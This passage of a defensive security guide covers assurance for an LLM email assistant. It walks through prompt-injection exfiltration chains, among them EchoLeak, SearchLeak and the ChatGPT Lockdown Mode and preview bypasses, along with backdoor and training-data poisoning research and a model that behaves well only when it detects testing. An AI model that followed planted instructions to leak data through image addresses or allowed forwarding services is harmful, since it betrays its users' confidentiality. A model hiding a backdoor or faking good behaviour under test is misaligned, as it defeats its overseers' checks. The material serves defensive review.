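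A recipient check in the assistant's own code would not have stopped this, because the server would have added the other recipient after the check approved the model's request to send the summary to the manager. Designs that track where each value comes from have the same limitation, since they assume the tool does what its interface describes. Limiting the server's network access might not have helped either, because a blind copy can leave through the same mail service as the original message.

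Checking postmark-mcp against known vulnerabilities would also have helped little. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) dates from 26 September, nine days after the malicious release, and has no CVE number. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* reports malware in a later version but no known vulnerabilities. An auditor therefore needs to search databases of malicious packages as well as databases of vulnerabilities.

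The best protection would have been to check with Postmark, which had never published its MCP server on that registry. A company already using an early version would have been safe if it had pinned that version and read the code changes before updating. Impersonation has continued since. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that imitated an official MCP server for databases and sent out information about the user's machine as soon as it was installed.

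Pinning works only for servers that the company runs itself. If a tool runs on its supplier's machines, the supplier can change the code at any time without sending the company a new file. The reviewer can keep a copy of the approved descriptions and regularly compare it with the current ones, but has to assume that the supplier has access to anything the assistant sends to the tool.

### What a file scan can't show about learned behaviour

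A file scanner looks for instructions that could run on the user's computer. It does not examine what the model has learned. Someone could train a model to leave out any mention of late payments whenever a certain phrase appears, then save it as a Safetensors file. The file would contain only numbers, and a scanner would correctly report that it was safe to load.

There are also theoretical limits on finding such backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the attacker is a malicious trainer, such as a company paid to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The paper proves two results under different assumptions.

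The first applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signature schemes exist. The trainer can make a backdoored copy of the classifier that behaves differently from the original only when the input contains a valid signature. With the secret key, the trainer can slightly alter any input to get the answer they want. Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the copy and the original differ. This guarantee covers only black-box testing, because someone who could inspect the copy might notice the part that checks signatures.

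The second result holds even when inspectors can see the architecture, weights and training data. It applies to particular learning methods that begin by choosing features at random, and it assumes that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. If the trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random choices, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

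Under the assumptions behind these two results, no inspection method can guarantee to find every backdoor. But neither result means that every backdoor is undetectable, and the second does not cover how companies train large language models. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their method works only if the task has a suitable mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that a task like summarising email does.

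An attacker may not need to control the training, because developers train language models on huge amounts of public text. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in each model they trained. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had expected an attacker to need a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The backdoor in the main experiments only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and it remains uncertain whether the same number of documents would work for subtler behaviour or for much larger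 models.

Provenance records, which document how a model was made and what went into it, address part of this problem. Erfan and colleagues describe several systems that produce them. AIBoMGen creates a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes of the data and details of the software environment. Others, such as Laminator and AICert, use special hardware to make the record harder to forge. A company can use such a record to confirm that nobody has replaced the model since training and that it came from the stated data. If that data later turns out to be poisoned, the company can also identify which of its applications are affected.

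A record of this kind can't show that the data was harmless. A hash identifies a dataset exactly, but it is just as valid if 250 of the documents are malicious. There is another gap, based on the second theorem: a trainer could accurately record the agreed algorithm and data but still manipulate the random choices. The record would therefore also have to establish where the random numbers came from.

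If the email assistant's model had a backdoor, the recipient check in ordinary code would still limit who could receive documents, but it would not detect that the model had left the late payments out of a summary.

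## Checking how the model's output is displayed

The recipient check covers only the messages the email assistant sends, but data can also leave through the page where the employee reads the assistant's answers. Models usually write answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures, and the application converts it into a web page. Engineers call it output rendering when an application turns a model's text into links, images, pages or running code on the user's screen.

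Markdown includes a picture by giving its address, and the server that the browser contacts to load the picture can record the full address. If planted text makes the model put another customer's prices in the address, the browser sends them to whoever runs the server, even if the server returns nothing and the employee sees only a broken image. An address of 2,000 characters, which common browsers accept, can hold about 300 words.

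None of this involves a tool call, so a reviewer should treat displaying an answer as an action, like sending an email, and add the display function to the list of sensitive operations.

### What the reviewer examines

The reviewer starts by listing every format the interface can display. The developers may have wanted only headings and lists, but a ready-made Markdown converter usually handles images too, and some accept raw HTML. The list should also cover every program that shows the assistant's output. The employee may use a phone app as well as a browser, and her manager reads the summary in a mail program, where the safeguards on the assistant's page don't apply.

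The next step is to find out which formats cause a network request.

| What the page displays | What sends a request | Does the user have to click? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Nothing | No request |
| Link | The browser, to open the linked page | Yes |
| Link with a preview | The browser or a server, to fetch a title and thumbnail | No |
| Picture | The browser, to load the file | No |
| Diagram, graph or formula | The library that draws it, if it loads fonts, pictures or code | Usually not |
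| Working web page | Any code on the page that contacts an address | Often not |

To check this for a particular application, the reviewer can pass fixed sample text directly to the display code and watch the browser's network panel. Because this bypasses the model, if no request appears, the reviewer knows that the display code, rather than a model refusal, prevented it.

The reviewer then looks at how the application sanitises answers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, recommends removing all formatting from answers except a small safe set. That set includes plain pictures, so this would not by itself stop the leak of the customer's prices. A sanitiser is more reliable if it works on the converted page, where every link has the same form however the model wrote it. Many assistants show an answer word by word as the model produces it, so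 a sanitiser that waits for the end of the answer may act after the browser has already sent a request.

The content security policy, a further layer of protection, is a set of browser rules listing the addresses a page may load content from or contact, with separate lists for pictures, scripts and other kinds of content. Reddy and Gujral advise developers to forbid everything by default, add only the addresses the application needs, and allow no scripts from the model's output. The email assistant's policy could allow pictures only from the company's server. The browser applies these rules however a picture got onto the page, so they still help when the model and the sanitiser have both failed. They don't normally stop a user from following a link to another site, so links need a separate check.

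Finally, the reviewer has to examine each allowed address. Some web services fetch any address a visitor gives them, for example to make a thumbnail. If such a service is on the allowed list, the browser can contact it, and the service then contacts the attacker's server. The policy can't block that second request, because the browser doesn't send it. Security engineers call this weakness server-side request forgery. An address is also unsafe to allow if outsiders can read its visitor logs, or if it returns scripts containing text supplied by the caller.

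If the assistant needs to show images from outside, Reddy and Gujral suggest loading them through the company's proxy, which would accept only addresses that the application has signed. This helps only if the application is selective about what it signs, because if it signs every address the model writes, the data can still leave through the proxy.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) allowed an outsider to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, discovered it. Copilot could not send email by itself, so a reviewer who looked only at its tools might have concluded that it could not leak data.

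The attack had four steps. In the first, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email while answering an employee's question about internal matters. Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier failed to flag the email, which was worded like ordinary business instructions to a human reader. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not reveal the source of the attack.

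In the second step, Copilot wrote an answer containing an outside web address that included confidential data. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link in Markdown. At this stage, the attacker would still have needed the employee to click the link.

A picture needed no click because the browser tried to load it immediately. Browsers are supposed to load pictures, so no safeguard failed at this third step. Microsoft's content security policy blocked the request when the picture's address was on an unknown server.

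The fourth link got around the policy. Its list of allowed addresses included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so the browser sent its request to Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server.

Aim Labs built a working demonstration of the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft reportedly made initial repairs in April. It completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published its advisory and Aim Labs published its research. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

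Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system. That claim seems too strong, since Willison's list of similar cases begins in April 2023 and EchoLeak, like them, was a demonstration by researchers. EchoLeak is still unusually instructive because it got past three separate safeguards.

| Link | Safeguard | Why it didn't help | Check that addresses it |
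|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's email enters the prompt | Injection classifier | The email resembled normal business mail | Review which sources the search may combine, and leave out external mail unless the user asks for it |
| Answer contains an outside address | Link removal | It missed some ways of writing a link | List every notation the display accepts, and sanitise the converted page |
| Browser loads the picture | None specific to this step | Loading pictures is normal behaviour | Watch for requests that occur without a click |
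| Request reaches the attacker | Content security policy | An allowed service forwarded it | Examine what each allowed address can do |

The checks differ in strength. A stricter list of allowed addresses would have stopped the automatic leak, but the employee could still have leaked data by clicking on a link. Removing every outside address from the converted page would have stopped both kinds of leak. Leaving external mail out of the prompt would have prevented the whole attack, but it would also have ruled out answers that draw on such mail, which the email assistant's user wants when she asks about a supplier.

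These judgements are made in hindsight. Reddy and Gujral worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack, and their table of which defences would stop which step is theoretical.

### SearchLeak and the sanitiser that ran too late

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, described a similar chain in the same product family. An attacker could obtain login codes, meeting details and private files from an employee who clicked one link. Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) critical and has fixed it.

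The attacker could put instructions for Copilot in a link, without planting anything in the employee's mail. This worked because Copilot's search page could take a query from its web address, as many search pages can, and the model treated the query as instructions. The link pointed to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that look for suspicious addresses would not have blocked it. Once the employee clicked, Copilot searched everything she had permission to read. Varonis had already found this weakness in the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised to find it in the business version too.

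Microsoft's sanitiser turned any HTML in Copilot's answer into inert text, but it ran only after the answer was complete. Until then, the browser rendered the unsanitised answer and requested any images in it. This is a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two steps happens first. Examining only the finished answer or testing the sanitiser alone would not have revealed the fault.

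The request still had to get past the content security policy, which allowed every address under Bing's domain. Bing's image search fetched pictures from addresses that users gave it. The last step of the attack therefore relied on the same class of weakness as EchoLeak, in a different Microsoft service.

This repetition exposes a gap in some standard advice. Reddy and Gujral tell developers to allow only the company's own addresses, but that rule would still let Microsoft allow Teams and Bing, since it owns both. What the services at an address do with a request matters more than who owns the address. An entry that covers a whole domain is especially hard to review because it includes every service hosted there, even those added later. Varonis recommends treating any allowed domain that fetches addresses for users as a possible route for leaking data, and sanitising text as it is displayed.

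According to Varonis, the attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. That is a good reason to use several layers of defence, but the reviewer should still report each weakness, because a later attack may combine it with others.

### Lockdown Mode and its price

A product can also prevent leaks by turning off the features that send requests. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it launched for enterprise plans in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also removes images from answers, turns off file downloads and live connections to other services, and blocks network access for code written in Canvas,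 ChatGPT's workspace for documents and programs. Deep Research, which gathers material for long reports, and Agent Mode, which carries out tasks on websites, are unavailable. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that people can still upload images and generate new ones.

A user who turns it on gives up much of ChatGPT's usefulness for work that needs current information or connected apps. OpenAI recommends it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considers it unnecessary for most people. Administrators of business accounts can choose which connected apps, and which actions within them, remain available. This preserves some of the usefulness, but each app they keep is another route by which data could leave, and someone has to review it.

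Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, likes Lockdown Mode because it uses fixed rules to restrict how data can leave, instead of using another model to judge what is safe. He also points out the awkward implication that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. According to the help page he quotes, Lockdown Mode addresses only the last stage of a theft, and planted text in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

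### Two flaws in ChatGPT's page preview

Lockdown Mode left one way for data to leave ChatGPT. ChatGPT can turn web page code in an answer into a working preview. Because anyone could have written that code, the preview runs in a sandbox, a restricted frame that can't read the user's ChatGPT data and needs permission to contact an outside address. Check Point Research, which had reported a leak from ChatGPT's code-execution container in March, found that a page in the preview could open a pop-up window that didn't have these restrictions.

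In The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), Eli Smadja of Check Point explains that ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups. The interception code ran inside the page, where the page could get around it. Removing the pop-up permission would have been much more dependable, because the browser itself would have enforced the ban.

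The flaw was more serious in ChatGPT Classic, an older desktop app, than in the browser version, because a pop-up could open without a click. Duggan (2026) reports in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* that a malicious custom version of ChatGPT could therefore send out the whole conversation while the user chatted with it. Attackers could also use the pop-up to show a fake update or login page that looked like part of ChatGPT. A reviewer who tested only the browser version would have underestimated the flaw.

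OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026 by removing the pop-up permissions from the preview's outer frame. Check Point confirmed that its technique no longer worked and published its findings on 5 November, describing no attacks that had used the flaw. According to Duggan, the page preview had arrived in February, the same month as Lockdown Mode. Anyone who compared what Lockdown Mode disabled with a complete list of what ChatGPT could display would have noticed that previews were still on. They might then have looked at the sandbox's permissions, which are short enough to read in a minute.

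After that repair, the preview still had another flaw, which OpenAI fixed on 26 October. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how an attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation through the normal sharing feature and send someone the link. When a signed-in user opened the link, the attacker's code ran with that user's access to ChatGPT and could read their private conversations. In the final version of the demonstration, the victim only had to open the link.

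The flaw came from combining two features that were harmless separately, the preview and an interactive graph that used a third-party mathematics library. The library accepted messages from other parts of the page without checking who had sent them, and it inserted their content into the main ChatGPT page. The preview couldn't read the main page, but it could send the library a message. A review of either feature alone would probably have missed the flaw.

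The content security policy nearly stopped the attack by blocking scripts written directly into the page and allowing others only from listed sites. But one of those sites was YouTube, where a service returned the caller's own text as part of a script. A reviewer therefore has to check whether any address on the script list could let an attacker's code in, as happened here, and whether any on the picture list could carry data out, as in EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

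OpenAI rated the report P1 for severity and paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thinks is a bit cheap for such a serious flaw. Check Point told The Hacker News that this vulnerability was different from the one it had found. Check Point's retest in September had shown that one technique no longer worked, but could not show whether there were other ways out of the preview.

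### Searching answers for secrets

Another safeguard is to search each answer for confidential text before displaying it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared such output filters with other defences. They put three secrets, including a login token, into the system prompt of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's safety filters turned off. A second copy of the model acted as the attacker, sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and revising its approach based on the replies.

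Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. With no defence, the chatbot soon revealed its full system prompt. Five defences tested singly failed after 39 to 277 rounds; four relied on instructions in the prompt and one screened the user's messages. The output filter blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt, and nothing leaked when it was used alone or with all the other defences. They then ran those two configurations three times each and again recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks for these runs, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

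The remaining configuration, which combined all the defences except the output filter, leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks. Each secret adds 0.30 to a leak's score, and none of these leaks scored above 0.10, so the attacker got fragments such as the chatbot's name or a phrase from its instructions, but no secret that the scoring could recognise. Combining the weaker defences worked better than the headline suggests, though this was a single run.

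The filter's perfect score mostly confirms that its code did what its designers intended. This is useful to know, because no wording can make a text search ignore a match, but information could still have got out. The researchers counted a leak when the reply contained an exact piece of the prompt, and the filter blocked replies on almost the same basis. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter, encoded it or paraphrased it, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers work mainly for a company that sells testing tools, which the paper recommends.

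Leaks are harder to detect in the email assistant's answers. A login token is a fixed string that should never appear in any answer, so a program can search for it. The assistant's confidential material is everything in the mailbox and the document store, and its job is to show that material to the employee. In EchoLeak, the stolen data belonged in an answer to that user, but the answer also sent the data somewhere else. A filter that allowed every confidential sentence would have missed the theft, but blocking them all would make the assistant useless.

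Listing acceptable destinations is usually easier than listing secrets. The application can compare every address in the converted page with a short approved list, without deciding whether the rest of the address contains anything sensitive. Reddy and Gujral also suggest looking for long, random-looking strings that might be encoded data. That could catch a stolen document, but a six-digit login code, which SearchLeak could also expose, is too short to stand out.

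Deep and colleagues conclude more simply that passwords and keys should stay out of prompts, however good the filter is. If ordinary code holds the credentials and uses them when a tool needs them, the model has no credentials to reveal.

### How the researchers found these flaws

Outside researchers discovered all four flaws, and writing persuasive prompts was only part of their work. Aim Labs studied which addresses Copilot's content security policy allowed and what the services at those addresses could do. Goyal first looked for what code in a preview could still communicate with, then traced messages between parts of the page. Check Point examined the sandbox's permissions. A team that only sent Copilot hostile emails and read the answers might have learned that it sometimes followed planted instructions, but not that Teams would forward a request. For the preview flaws, the model only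 had to produce a page, which it could do without breaking its rules.

The researchers did this without the vendors' source code, because a browser has to receive the policy, the sandbox permissions and much of the page's code to display the product. A customer can therefore do much of this review too, with the vendor's permission where testing touches its servers. What happens on those servers is harder to see from outside, including any sanitising and which internal services forward requests.

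TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that, after the Lockdown Mode bypass, Check Point urged organisations to look beyond the model to the applications, connectors and other components around it. The company with the email assistant can start with its own display, which needs far fewer features than ChatGPT's. Summaries of supplier mail rarely require outside pictures, link previews or working web pages, so the developers can remove all three without losing much. They can also send the manager's copy as plain text, although her mail program may still turn a web address into a link.

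## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

By now the company with the email assistant could have a list of threats, a code scan, a dependency audit, a review of the display and a red-team report. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence supports the claim the company cares about. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, so that others can check the reasoning.

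The idea comes from industries that manage physical danger, where engineers write a safety case to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the safety case's formal introduction to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare organisations and people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it.

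In August 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced projects to sketch safety cases for advanced AI. In November it published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), written with the Centre for the Governance of AI. Developers using the template describe how a model might help with cyberattacks, choose test tasks that represent those dangers, and connect the results to a claim about risk. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their safety policies. Most of this work concerns what a model can do, but the same structure suits an application.

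### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case needs a precise claim, evidence, and an argument that links the two, according to AISI. It also needs a context, which states the version, users and setting that the claim covers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds defeaters, which are doubts that could weaken the case.

Barrett and colleagues give an invented example of a claim that developers could take an AI system offline within seven days of detecting a new type of cyberattack. They divide the response into monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. These steps add up to seven days only if each follows the last without delay. They write such assumptions into the case as "side-claims", where a reviewer can challenge them. A successful shutdown drill is evidence for the last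 step, but a reviewer might doubt that staff would follow the procedure under pressure.

Defeaters come in three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a recording of the email assistant sending a test file to a stranger. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as when Shaw found that most of a benchmark's attack texts had never reached the model. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence, even if correct, doesn't establish the claim. For example, testers may correctly report that no email went to an outsider, but if the model refused every attempt, their result doesn't show that the recipient check works.

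### One claim about the email assistant

Suppose the company wants to claim that text from an outside sender cannot cause company data to leave. The context has to define the claim's terms. "Company data" could mean everything in the mailbox and the document store. "Leave" could mean reaching anyone outside the company except the model's provider, which receives every prompt under contract. The claim covers only what the software does, not what an employee does after reading a false summary, such as deciding to send a stranger a contract. Another assumption is that the outsider has no stolen password.

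For the claim to be true, the company also has to restrict the design. If the assistant is allowed to email suppliers, planted text could make it include confidential details in a message the employee requested. This version therefore sends email only to company addresses, and only as plain text.

The argument is that the claim holds if the company has listed every route by which data can leave and closed each one, and if the running system is the one that reviewers examined.

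| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What a clean red-team result adds |
|---|---|---|
| The list of routes out is complete | Data-flow diagram, compared with the configuration, network rules and traffic logs | Some support, because testers might have found a route that nobody listed |
| The mail tool sends only to company addresses, and no other code can send mail | Code analysis, a list of who holds the mail credentials, and direct calls to the tool with outside addresses | Little, unless the logs show that forbidden calls reached the check |
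| Displaying an answer sends no data outside | Sample text passed to the display code, the content security policy, and a review of what each allowed address does | Some, if testers watched network traffic as well as reading answers |
| Packages and connected tools send data nowhere else | Dependency audit, fixed versions, and limits on the server's network access | Almost nothing, because a malicious package can act without any message |
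| The running system is the one reviewers examined | File hashes, configuration records and a log of changes | Nothing |

Red-teaming helps most with the first sub-claim. Reviewers can check a known route by reading code, but they can't check routes they haven't thought of. If skilled testers try hard to get data out and fail, that gives some reason to think the list of routes is complete. It doesn't prove that data cannot get out, because no number of failed attempts rules out a later success.

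The company does better to keep the claim that an outsider's message cannot cause a leak, and to rely on code that enforces it. It could instead make a weaker claim, for example that such a message causes a leak in fewer than one case in a thousand. Barrett and colleagues describe this as a choice between a strong claim with less confidence and a modest claim with more. Testing could support the modest claim for a stated kind of message. But an attacker can resend whichever message works, so an average over messages is the wrong measure for a deliberate attack.

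### How one wrong assumption defeats the claim

Suppose the content security policy allows images only from the company's own domain. A reviewer passes sample text to the display code and sees the browser contact only that domain. The reviewer concludes that displaying an answer sends no data outside the company.

If the domain also hosts a thumbnail service that forwards requests, an attacker could plant text that sends another customer's prices to the attacker's server through an address the policy allows. EchoLeak relied on this kind of weakness.

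The reviewer's observation was accurate, but the argument also relied on an unwritten, mistaken assumption that an allowed address keeps what it receives. The overall claim needs every sub-claim to be true, so this error defeats it no matter how good the evidence is about the mail tool and the packages.

Recording the assumption that "no allowed address forwards requests" as a side-claim makes someone responsible for checking it. Removing pictures from answers would be better still, because the argument would no longer need the assumption. When two designs do the same job, the one whose assurance case depends on fewer assumptions is easier to defend.

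### How doubts add up

High confidence in a case with many parts requires very high confidence in each part. If the company were 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, and the doubts were independent, it could be only about 77% sure that all five were true (0.95⁵). Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for a seven-component fragment of a case and found that 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each component. They think developers would find that very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about future events.

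More evidence for a sub-claim can help, but only if it is different enough from what the company already has. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for this. If C is the claim, E₁ the first piece of evidence and E₂ the second, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The left side is the factor by which E₂ raises confidence in the claim. It is large when E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely given both E₁ and the claim.

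To take invented numbers, suppose a code scan leaves the company 80% confident in the sub-claim that only the mail tool can send mail. Suppose also that a second check would certainly pass if the sub-claim is true. If that check is a network test that would pass only 30% of the time when the sub-claim is false, a pass raises confidence to 93%. If it is another scanner with nearly the same list of sensitive functions, it might pass 95% of the time even when the sub-claim is false. A pass would then raise confidence to only 81%, so a second report from a similar scanner may add little evidence.

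Kaur describes a more serious form of dependence. If a model detects that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for behaving well, behavioural tests can show only how it behaves under that strategy, however many are run. Evidence from code that restricts the model's actions does not have this problem.

People who built a system also tend to notice the evidence in its favour. Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning some reviewers, including outsiders, to find flaws in the argument. A written list of doubts lets others see their work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes such a list for an illustrative case about AI agents. For each doubt, the list gives the part of the argument it targets, its status and its seriousness. One unresolved doubt, rated high, is that an AI might act faster than its overseers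 can respond. A decision-maker should know about unresolved doubts before approving the system, even though they don't mean the case will fail.

### When evidence expires

Each piece of evidence describes the system as it was when the evidence was collected. A new model makes old red-team results doubtful, but it doesn't affect a recipient check in ordinary code. A new system prompt can matter almost as much as a new model, as Cartagena and Teixeira's results for GPT-5.2 suggest. After a package update, the dependencies need a new audit, and the code may need a new scan if the update opens another path to the mail function. A new diagram library or phone app may change what the display can contact, so that needs to be checked again.

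Some evidence can become invalid even when the company changes nothing. A supplier can update a rented model or a remote tool, and the team that runs an allowed address can add a forwarding service. For each item of evidence, the company should therefore record the versions it covers and the events that would invalidate it, including events at suppliers.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) say in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that red-teaming needs repeating, especially after a structural change to the application. They also warn that an attack success rate describes one session and may not be reproducible, so a changed rate alone doesn't prove that a system has become better or worse. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) proposes linking claims to live measurements. For the email assistant, a sudden rise in rejected tool calls could trigger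 a review, but the absence of a rise would not show that the claim still holds.

### Criticisms of assurance cases

The oldest complaint about assurance cases is that they can become "paper safety", documents that people write to justify decisions they have already made. Feakins and colleagues accept that this happens when developers do the work badly. They propose starting the case at the beginning of development and letting it influence the design. They compare AI with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made over years, not only because it flew safely in tests. They think much of the work on AI safety cases wrongly concentrates on the moment of release.

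Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the objection in principle, but a company under pressure to launch still has a reason to look for a convincing argument before it looks for facts that might undermine it. In practice, the reply holds only to the extent that the people who challenge the case are independent.

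Bowen and colleagues object that an assurance case requires only one compelling argument from developers, who can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues consider this a misreading of British military practice, in which evaluation continues until equipment goes out of service. But they also find faults in published AI cases. In one, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient.

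Many practitioners also distrust numerical confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite a study of 19 practitioners in which 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, say that its absolute values have little significance and recommend it for comparing arguments. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models estimate the probabilities to make them reproducible, but the estimates could still be wrong.

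It is also unclear how well a method designed for accidents transfers to attacks, because an attacker deliberately looks for the weakest sub-claim. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) says that industries have used safety cases for six decades. That record shows that engineers and regulators find them workable, but it doesn't show how many accidents they prevented, and it offers less guidance about adaptive opponents. A safety case is most useful for a narrow claim like the company's, where a reader can find the assumption about forwarding and check it. A case for "the assistant is safe" would need so many assumptions that few people could check them all.

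### What standards and laws ask for

Several standards and laws now require or recommend evidence beyond testing, though none of them asks for the whole argument above.

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a voluntary list of 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters. The current stable release is version 1.0. Level 1 is for all AI applications, level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data, and level 3 for critical uses. The email assistant belongs at level 2 or higher. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for securing AI agents.

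NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI through "overlays". These will cover generative AI, predictive AI and agents, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), published in January, is an outline for predictive AI, so it has limited relevance to the email assistant. NIST also held a workshop that month on a preliminary draft of the related Cyber AI Profile. A buyer should check for later versions before naming the overlays or the profile in a contract. The overlays may appear under another name, because the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, dates a renaming to October 2026.

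The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains 13 principles. It became the basis of EN 304 223, a nearly identical standard that the European standards body ETSI published in December 2025. To meet the standard, developers must model threats, limit the system's permissions on other systems to what it needs, and keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts, though the standard doesn't make these legal duties. They should also treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

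The EU AI Act's strictest security duties apply to high-risk systems, which normally include tools that score job applicants but not ordinary email assistants. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so suppliers need to check which date is now in force.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. The duty to report actively exploited flaws starts on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The Act would generally not cover an assistant that a company builds only for its own staff, but it would cover some of the products the company buys. The draft standard *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* sets out principles such as security by design and secure default settings.

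| Document | Design evidence | Code evidence | Dependency evidence | Evidence about displayed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's AISVS | Yes, including access control and agents | No separate chapter, but suggested for use in code reviews | Yes, for models and tool servers | A chapter on output control |
| NIST's SP 800-53, which the overlays adapt | Yes | Yes, including static analysis | Yes | General output filtering only |
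| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code | Yes, including threat models and permissions | Secure-coding training, but no specific code review | Yes, including an inventory and checks on suppliers | Nothing on rendering |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, including a description of the architecture | Authorities can demand source code under certain conditions | Description of third-party models and tools used | Nothing specific to rendering |
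| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, including a risk assessment | Regular security tests and reviews | Yes, including a bill of materials | Nothing specific to rendering |

The last column is the weakest. A company could satisfy every specific provision of the ETSI standard without anyone examining what an allowed image URL does. General duties to model threats and withstand attacks should cover this, but only if the people doing the work already know to check it.

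### Giving reviewers access without leaks

A vendor may refuse to show its code because it fears losing trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to reduce that risk.

The technical option is "de facto" white-box access through a remote interface. In one version, the developer gives auditors full access to a mock model and mock data. The auditors use these to write tests, which the developer then runs on the real system. Such interfaces need careful design because some internal values could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

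Auditors can work in a secure room at the developer's premises as a physical safeguard. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. The legal safeguards are confidentiality agreements, written terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest, taken largely from financial auditing. Casper and colleagues point out that employees already know a developer's secrets and may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors try to hire them.

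These arrangements should be easier to make for an application than for a model's weights. A reviewer could read the recipient check and the display code on a vendor's laptop, then test a copy of the product filled with invented mail. This would be enough to check most of the sub-claims about the email assistant. Unless the law requires access, developers have strong incentives to limit it, so getting it still depends on bargaining power.

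### What a buyer can ask a vendor for

A customer too small to obtain an audit can still ask for documents. The ETSI standard gives it some support. Developers must tell the organisations that run their systems about threats they could not resolve, and should share test findings, design records and support for evaluating model changes. A buyer of an email assistant could ask for:

- a data-flow diagram that includes background jobs, and the permissions of every credential;
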